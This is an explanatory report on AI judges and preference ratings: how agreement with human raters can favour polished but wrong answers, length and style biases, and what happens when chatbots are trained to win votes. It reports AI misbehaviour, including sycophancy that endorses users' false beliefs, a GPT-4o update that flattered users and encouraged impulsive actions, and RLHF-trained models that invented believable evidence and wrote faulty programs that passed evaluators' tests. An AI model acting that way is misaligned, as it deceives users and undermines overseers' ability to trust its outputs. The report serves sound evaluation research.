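Experts can also agree with each other much more than lay raters do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), both groups scored emotional-support answers on three scales, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 among experts, measured by weighted kappa, and from 0.08 to 0.27 among lay raters, on a similar measure. Raters who agree more provide a more consistent standard for checking a model judge, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

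In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay participants rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions that patients had posted online, but the two groups used different scales. The physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, and flagged invented facts. The lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand, how useful they were for deciding what to do, and how trustworthy they seemed. This design can show whether lay people trust answers that physicians consider inaccurate, but not how often they would choose the worse of two answers, because nobody asked them to choose.

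Arenas for experts collect such choices, but only from experts. *SciArena* (2025) gathered over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. By November 2025, *MedArena* had 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, most of whom had at least five years of licensed experience. To compare experts with lay voters, researchers could show lay people the same pairs of answers and have someone else check the facts. They would need the separate check because a clinician's vote is still a preference, and even specialists have missed planted errors in their own fields.

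## How can a judge agree with raters and still be wrong about the facts?

A judge can agree with raters by making the same mistakes. If raters tend to pick the more polished answer even when it is wrong, a judge that looks only at polish can agree with them more often than a judge that is always right. Common ways of choosing, training and correcting judges make these shared mistakes more likely. It is unclear how much this affects today's judges, because studies rarely have both preference votes and correctness labels for the same answers. Some judges also have style biases that people don't share.

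### A constructed example

As an invented example, suppose 100 pairs of answers each contain one right answer and one wrong one. In 70 pairs, the right answer is also the more polished, and raters pick it 90% of the time. In the other 30, the wrong answer is more polished, and raters pick the right one 40% of the time. One judge always picks the more polished answer, and another always picks the right one.

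| | Right answer more polished | Wrong answer more polished | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Raters pick the right answer | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Polish judge agrees with raters | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Perfect judge agrees with raters | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Polish judge is right | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect judge is right | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the polish judge, which is wrong 30% of the time, over a judge that is never wrong.

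To see what the gap depends on, let c be the share of pairs in which polish and correctness conflict. Let h be how often raters pick the right answer in those pairs, and a how often they pick it in the rest. Agreement with the raters is then:

Polish judge: (1 − c)a + c(1 − h)

Perfect judge: (1 − c)a + ch

The terms containing a are identical, so the polish judge leads by c(1 − 2h). Here that is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8), or 6 percentage points. The polish judge leads whenever raters pick the right answer in fewer than half of the conflicting pairs, however accurate they are on the others.

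The invented 40% is close to a real estimate. Based on Wu and Aji's ratings, crowd raters would pick a short correct answer over a long one with several major errors 42% of the time. For their better-educated raters, the figure is 69%. Using that figure in this example would put the perfect judge 11 points ahead. But Wu and Aji planted those errors, and nobody knows how often the more polished answer is the less correct one on a site like Arena.

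Random mistakes would not reverse the order. Suppose raters are still right 75% of the time overall, but their mistakes are unrelated to polish. The perfect judge still agrees with them 75% of the time, while the polish judge's agreement drops to 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. In general, if raters make random mistakes at rate e, a judge with accuracy q agrees with them e + q(1 − 2e) of the time. As long as e is below one half, a more accurate judge agrees with raters more often.

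Adding raters removes random mistakes but makes shared ones more common. If three raters vote independently on each conflicting pair, and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and the polish judge's lead grows from 6 points to 9.

Agreement with raters can rank two imperfect judges in the wrong order even when the raters usually get the conflicting pairs right. If raters pick the right answer in 60% of those pairs, the perfect judge now agrees with them more often than the polish judge does, 81% to 75%. But a judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair agrees with raters only 69% of the time, so it still ranks below the polish judge, which is right 70% of the time. The polish judge ranks higher because its mistakes fall on pairs where raters also make many mistakes. Real judges are all imperfect, so this comparison is closer to the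 choice developers face.

### Choosing and training judges on votes

The simplest way for raters' biases to reach a judge is through selection. A developer tries several models and prompts and keeps the combination that agrees most with the raters, which favours judges that share their biases.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gives an example of votes selecting a worse judge. The study compared several ways of reducing bias in five judges. One had the judge reason step by step. A combined method added scores on five criteria and ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers and recording a tie if the verdicts differed. Soumik tested the judges on 400 MT-Bench votes and about 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

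| Judge | Method | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | Basic prompt | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Combined | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic prompt | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 69.5% | 78.0% |

Anyone choosing a method by its agreement with human votes would use the combined method for both models. For Llama that would lower accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, and for Claude it would mean giving up the better method. The cause is probably ties rather than a bias towards polished answers. Some MT-Bench votes are ties, so a judge can raise its agreement by declaring ties, but on LLMBar every tie counts as a mistake. The method with the best agreement can therefore be worse at clear-cut cases, but the result doesn't show that selection made the judges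 more biased towards style.

Training a judge on votes can pass on raters' biases more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the preference data used to train all four reward models in their study. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. The trained models favored jargon much more strongly than this slight preference in the data. In pairs where the researchers had added jargon to one answer, people chose the version with more jargon only about a fifth of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in over half the pairs.

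A likely explanation is that answers with technical terms often come from a more knowledgeable source, so jargon helps a model predict the labels even if raters don't like it. The study found a similar pattern across its five features (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user). On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

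The training data also includes OffsetBias, a dataset that researchers built to counteract judges' biases, so the data doesn't consist only of human votes. But the same study shows that changing the data changes the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the version with the exaggerated feature loses, then continued training. The share of pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. They still measured success by agreement with people, so their method would not reveal a bias that the models and the raters share.

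### Correcting a judge until it matches the votes

Developers can also correct a judge for a known bias and keep the correction because it brings the judge closer to the votes. The best-known case is AlpacaEval. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

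The developers originally did not adjust for length because people had similar biases in the data they analysed. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate people, but this choice left a bias in place because raters shared it. Length was also easy to exploit. When researchers asked the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

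Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m to b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

In this formula, logistic is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and θ is a model's general strength. The second term is the effect of length, where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ_m is the length coefficient. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. In the last term, γ_x measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ lets that difficulty affect each model differently.

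After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win probability over all instructions. Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ_m is 0.6. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term adds 0.46, and the judge prefers the longer answer 61% of the time. Without the length term, the figure is 50%.

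The correction made the scores much harder to inflate. The baseline model's concise version now scored 41.9%, its ordinary version 50% and its detailed version 51.6%. An older GPT-4 whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's rose 20 places on the leaderboard.

The length correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick produced a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with an uncorrected rate of 3.7%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

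Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected scores with Arena's ratings to check whether they were more representative of human judgments. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Two other ways of adjusting for length reached 0.95 and 0.96, and the regression's higher correlation was one reason they preferred it.

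The researchers call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus more on surface features than on qualities such as factuality. Arena did not yet adjust its ratings for length, so the higher correlation suggests the judge had rewarded length differently from the voters, probably more strongly. It can't show that the corrected judge was more accurate.

If the judge and the voters had rewarded length equally, correcting only the judge would probably have lowered its correlation with the votes. The researchers would then have had a reason to reject the correction, even if it made the judge more accurate. The same would happen with a correction that stopped a judge from rewarding confident mistakes, if voters reward them too. After the length correction, asking a model for longer answers changes its score less. This is stronger evidence that the correction works, because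 it doesn't depend on votes.

### Two corrections in opposite directions

A later study found that judges reward length less than voters do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six judges with Arena voters on up to 5,000 prompts. In simplified form, their model is:

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × feature

The model estimates human preference as an underlying score from votes. A positive γ means the judge gives the feature more credit than voters do, and a negative γ means it gives less. Each judge's coefficients are on its own scale, so the signs are easier to compare across judges than the sizes.

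| Feature | Range of γ across the six judges |
|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 |

All six judges valued length less and bold text more than voters did. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge that AlpacaEval uses, also had a negative length coefficient (−0.90). The judges may still have liked long answers, but less than voters did.

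This seems to contradict the AlpacaEval result, where removing the judge's preference for length brought it closer to voters. Maia Polo and colleagues think the difference comes from the methods, since their study used individual votes, while Dubois and colleagues used ratings of whole models. The instructions may also have contributed, because three of the six judges were told to value concision. But the prompt for the three GPT judges didn't mention concision, and their coefficients were negative too.

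Noise is another possible explanation. Suppose a judge values length exactly as voters do, but its scores are noisy. Its scores then capture only part of what voters want, and length helps predict the rest, so the analysis would make the judge appear to undervalue length. Noise is less likely to explain the result for bold text. Voters also seem to like bold text slightly, so noise should have made that coefficient negative.

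The two corrections work in opposite directions. The AlpacaEval regression removes credit for length, while the later method adds it, and each brought judges closer to Arena's voters by its own measure. Neither study checked which answers were correct, so a better match with votes is weak evidence that a correction has removed a bias in any absolute sense.

Maia Polo and colleagues recommend correcting judges relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people, because removing a feature that both people and judges value could widen the gap between them. They also point out that some of the differences between people and judges may be human biases. Their advice is sensible for predicting votes, but if the goal is to find the correct answer, following it would preserve the raters' biases and could add some that the judge didn't have.

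### How judges weigh style and facts

In the 2023 experiment with planted errors, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined how later judges weigh qualities such as length and correctness. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

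The researchers asked the judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The instructions did not tell the judges to give style the most weight.

This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. The same prompt asked for all the scores, so a judge's overall impression may have shaped its style score, as may happen with human raters. Correctness also correlated highly with the overall score. The researchers warn that the criteria are not necessarily independent, and a model that writes well may also be right more often.

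Their second experiment is more informative because they changed the answers themselves. They took the answers of the highest-scoring model and made one kind of change to all of them, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Reduction in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

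The researchers introduced factual errors by, for example, changing a claim that a condition always holds to a claim that it never holds. The judge penalized one such error in every answer far less than a rude tone. But the comparison is uneven, because the sarcastic version changed the tone of the whole answer while the wrong version changed only one fact. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, even though the instructions said to keep the factual claims. No human raters compared the edited answers, and people might also strongly dislike an obnoxious assistant. The experiment therefore shows that the judge gave a serious error little weight, but not whether it did so because people do.

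Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' results on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Arena's human ratings, but only at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena's ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with those tests, at 0.68 and 0.65. One would expect this pattern if the judge had learned what voters like but was worse than they were at recognizing ability. With only eight models, however, any correlation below about 0.7 could be chance, and the differences between these figures are uncertain.

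Some of the difference could also come from the questions. HELM and LiveBench use different questions from Arena-Hard-Auto, so a model can do well on one and badly on another without any error by the judge. But the researchers found that replacing the Arena-Hard questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking. They suggest that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject.

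For a broader comparison, the researchers built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained on different sets of example conversations. Versions trained on larger sets generally did better on all three parts of SOS-Bench, but not on Arena-Hard-Auto, which is scored by an AI judge. So a judge's scores can miss improvements that show up on tests with known answers. Arena-Hard-Auto is the only judge-based benchmark the researchers studied in detail, and they warn against assuming that others have the same biases.

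### Biases that judges do not share with people

Checking a judge against raters' votes can expose a bias that the judge has and the raters lack. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes one such bias. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. In one test, the judge also saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the given answer matched it.

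Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, but only 47.8% when expressions of doubt were added. Its accuracy on wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, because it rejected more hedged answers whether they were right or wrong, not because it checked them more carefully. The much larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance of correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

In a separate test with pairs of answers, adding expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers made AI judges switch to the weaker model's answers in over 30% of cases. The study's human judges based their verdicts on correctness and did not penalize the doubt. But in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd raters who had to look up facts themselves reported more errors in cautious answers. An AI judge that penalizes doubt may therefore agree with careless raters, so comparing its verdicts with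 human votes will expose the bias only if the raters are careful.

Flattery gives a similar result. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the response that agreed excessively with the user about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The judges were therefore not simply copying these participants' preferences, though they could have learned to favour agreement from other people's votes.

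It is less clear whether people share judges' preference for formatting. Soumik gave judges pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

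That human figure comes from two annotators and 30 pairs, so it could easily be off by 15 points. It also conflicts with the findings of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters strongly preferred structure but had instructions that drew attention to formatting. The two results don't establish whether judges exaggerate people's taste for formatting or only reproduce it.

Judges also differ in how much they favor longer answers. Soumik had a language model lengthen answers without adding new facts, and measured how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one. The difference was 44 percentage points for Llama 3.3-70B, 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −4 for GPT-4o and −12 for Claude Sonnet 4. If all judges simply inherited raters' taste for length, their preferences should be more alike.

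A judge may also disagree with raters because it notices more mistakes. GPT-4 was better than Wu and Aji's crowd raters at rejecting major errors, and a check against crowd votes would have counted many of those better verdicts as failures. The level of agreement with raters therefore doesn't prove whether a judge is good or bad. Determining that requires a test with correctness labels, such as JudgeBench.

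### What a stricter prompt can cost

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that telling judges to ignore presentation works but can also stop them from recognizing real differences in quality. They tested three recent judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and varied whether an answer displayed citations and other signs of evidence.

In 200 pairs, the two answers had the same content but only one had citations, so the correct verdict was a tie. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the effect. Source labels seemed to matter most, and the judges often described the cited answers as better supported or easier to verify. Stricter prompts turned most of these verdicts into ties.

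The researchers then tested pairs with a moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one without citations gave all the evidence, while the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer every time, so the display of citations did not outweigh a real difference in quality in these pairs.

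When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, those two judges chose it between 11% and 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. That prompt was a deliberate stress test that pushed judges towards ties, so the correctness-first results are a better guide to ordinary use.

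The judges could still spot plain mistakes. When one answer was right and the other wrong, they chose the right one at least 93% of the time in the reported tests, even when only the wrong answer had citations. But those mistakes were deliberate changes to the final answer, and many factual errors in chatbots' answers are harder to see.

A two-step procedure recovered most of the lost distinctions. A model first rewrote each answer as a standard record of its conclusion, supporting evidence and any gaps, without the citation formatting. The judge then compared the records. All three judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, but the procedure cost more than five times as much as a single verdict. The first step also did some of the judging, since it recorded missing evidence explicitly, and a mistake there would carry into the final verdict.

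## What happens when models are trained to win these ratings?

Training a chatbot to win preference ratings usually makes people like its answers more, but the answers can also become longer, more agreeable and more convincing when they are wrong. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards. Two public episodes in April 2025 involved major commercial releases, but the companies' statements don't separate the effect of user ratings from other causes.

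### How a small bias grows

When developers train a chatbot to score well with a reward model built from votes, they usually also penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. Training then maximises:

reward − λ × drift

Drift measures how much the chatbot's probabilities for its answers have changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A small bias in the votes can grow at two points. First, the reward model may exaggerate it, as the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon. Then the chatbot improves whatever is easiest to improve. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each corrected factual error and a tenth of a point for every 20 extra words. A chatbot that doesn't know the right facts can't correct its errors, but it can earn the same point by writing 200 more words. Training will then mostly make its answers longer, even though the reward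 model also rewards accuracy.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect by training Llama-7B, an early Meta model, on three sets of preferences. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to open-ended questions, used human raters' labels. Stack used upvotes from a technical forum, and RLCD used preferences generated by software.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
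|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty on drift, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

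The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training examples. The models' confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and many of those predictions were wrong.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the untrained version in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The results were just as close on the other two datasets. OpenAI models judged these comparisons, so a bias toward longer answers could explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained version won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although those answers were longer on average. The researchers suspect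 that the drift penalty kept the chatbot from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to write more.

Better data sometimes helped. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers had no advantage, training made the chatbot's answers shorter, and they beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

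Training with votes doesn't always work this way, since one chatbot in Huang and colleagues' arena improved without writing longer answers.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways such as endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, but being truthful also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

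The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because they had picked each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model.

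Crowd raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the mistaken belief. The result therefore shows that a well-written falsehood can convince people who may not already believe it, but it gives little evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Optimising for the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

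In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer endorsed the false belief about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced that to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a false answer when a truthful one was available.

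*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the original claim and found support for a weaker version. It analysed votes from Arena and two other datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. Votes can therefore reward sycophancy on some topics without teaching models to flatter users on every topic.

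### More convincing without being more correct

The most direct evidence that this training can mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with correctness labels. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

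The reading task used one reward model trained on Arena votes and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, not on votes, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to decide whether the models' outputs were correct, with bonuses for being right.

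| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The flawed rewards were probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

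The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Larger models might also become more accurate when trained with the same rewards, because they are more capable.

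The human labels got worse, which is worrying for anyone checking an AI judge against them. With the Arena-based reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. A perfect judge's agreement with the evaluators would have fallen from 59.2% to 51.8%, although the judge had not changed. A judge misled by the same arguments could have kept its agreement high.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

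The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes a test of the update without the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

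OpenAI's testing failed to catch the problem before the release. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. The results were positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

If people tend to reward agreement, a model that agrees too much will pass a test based on what they like. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. It has since said it would add one and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

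### Two versions of Llama 4

Earlier that month, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) had introduced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released for download. In the statement Willison quotes, Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

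The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version of the same model was much less popular, ranking only 32nd, and style probably explains part of the gap. But Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it had customised the experimental version, and the rankings don't show which version was more accurate.

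### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also optimise for votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, and they say their experience on the site prompted the study.

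Picking the highest scorer inflates the published score, partly through luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company free to choose would publish the higher score. Among 27 identical models with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

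LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that these simulations mix luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

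Arena is right that fresh votes will remove the luck, but they won't remove an advantage that comes from style. If a company tries 27 versions with different tones and answer lengths, it may choose the one whose style voters like best, and new voters with the same tastes will keep favoring it. Arena replied that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement. Arena takes roughly that view, and calls it positive when testing helps models "optimize for millions of real people's preferences".

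The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions privately. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could do so if the site had capacity. If a company had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena also planned to label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison goes further in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), asking for the number of versions a company tested and the scores of those it held back.

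Companies can also train models on data they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. GPT-4o then compared their answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%.

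Arena objects that an AI judge scored this test, so it doesn't show that human votes would rise as much. The flat MMLU scores don't prove that the gains were superficial either, because training on real users' requests could improve a model's writing or coding without adding to its knowledge. The researchers would have needed correctness labels for the Arena-Hard questions to tell whether the answers had become more accurate or only more appealing to GPT-4o.

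## How often do judges pick the right answer when the right answer is known?

The best model judges now pick the right answer in more than nine out of ten pairs on JudgeBench, a test built from hard questions with known answers. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 57%, though under a stricter scoring rule. Cheap judges and reward models still do much worse, particularly when the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. In one small test, judges also performed close to chance at spotting false claims in ordinary prose without a reference to check against.

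### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) ranks three criteria for judging an answer. Following the instructions comes first, then correctness, and style matters only between answers that meet both. Its example is a question about the capital of Spain. "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so "Barcelona", though wrong, is a better answer. "Madrid" beats both, however plainly it is written. This ranking is a view about what judges should value, but it gives a definite winner whenever one answer is right and the other is wrong.

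LLMBar, which Soumik used to compare ways of correcting judges, tests only the first step. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) checked whether judges could pick the output that followed the instruction. Even the best judges of the time had a lot of room for improvement, though better prompts brought them closer to human evaluators.

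To test the second step, Tan and colleagues took hard questions from existing tests with checkable answers: college-level multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. This produced 350 pairs, of which 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding.

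Automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, and a judge could then pick the answer marked correct just by noticing the formatting. So the researchers had GPT-4o-mini also check each solution, ignoring format, and removed the answers where it disagreed with the automatic checker.

Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't find the right one by recognising a better model's style. Length doesn't help much either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that only nine of the 350 pairs differ in length by more than a factor of two. When the lengths differ noticeably, the right answer is the longer one about half the time. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), always picking the longer answer was right in 46.7% of JudgeBench pairs. A judge that agreed with raters only because both favoured long answers would do no better than chance on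 these pairs.

One drawback of the method is that the pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o became the best judge in the comparison, although its score also fell slightly, from 56.6% to 53.9%. A ranking of judges can therefore depend on which model wrote the answers.

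### What a guess is worth

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The judge scores a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different answer when the order changes, it gets no point.

A judge that flips a coin each time has a one-in-two chance of being right in each order, so it scores ½ × ½, or 25%. Other kinds of guessing earn different scores:

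| How the judge guesses | Score with one order | Score with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Picks consistently by something irrelevant | 50% | 50% |

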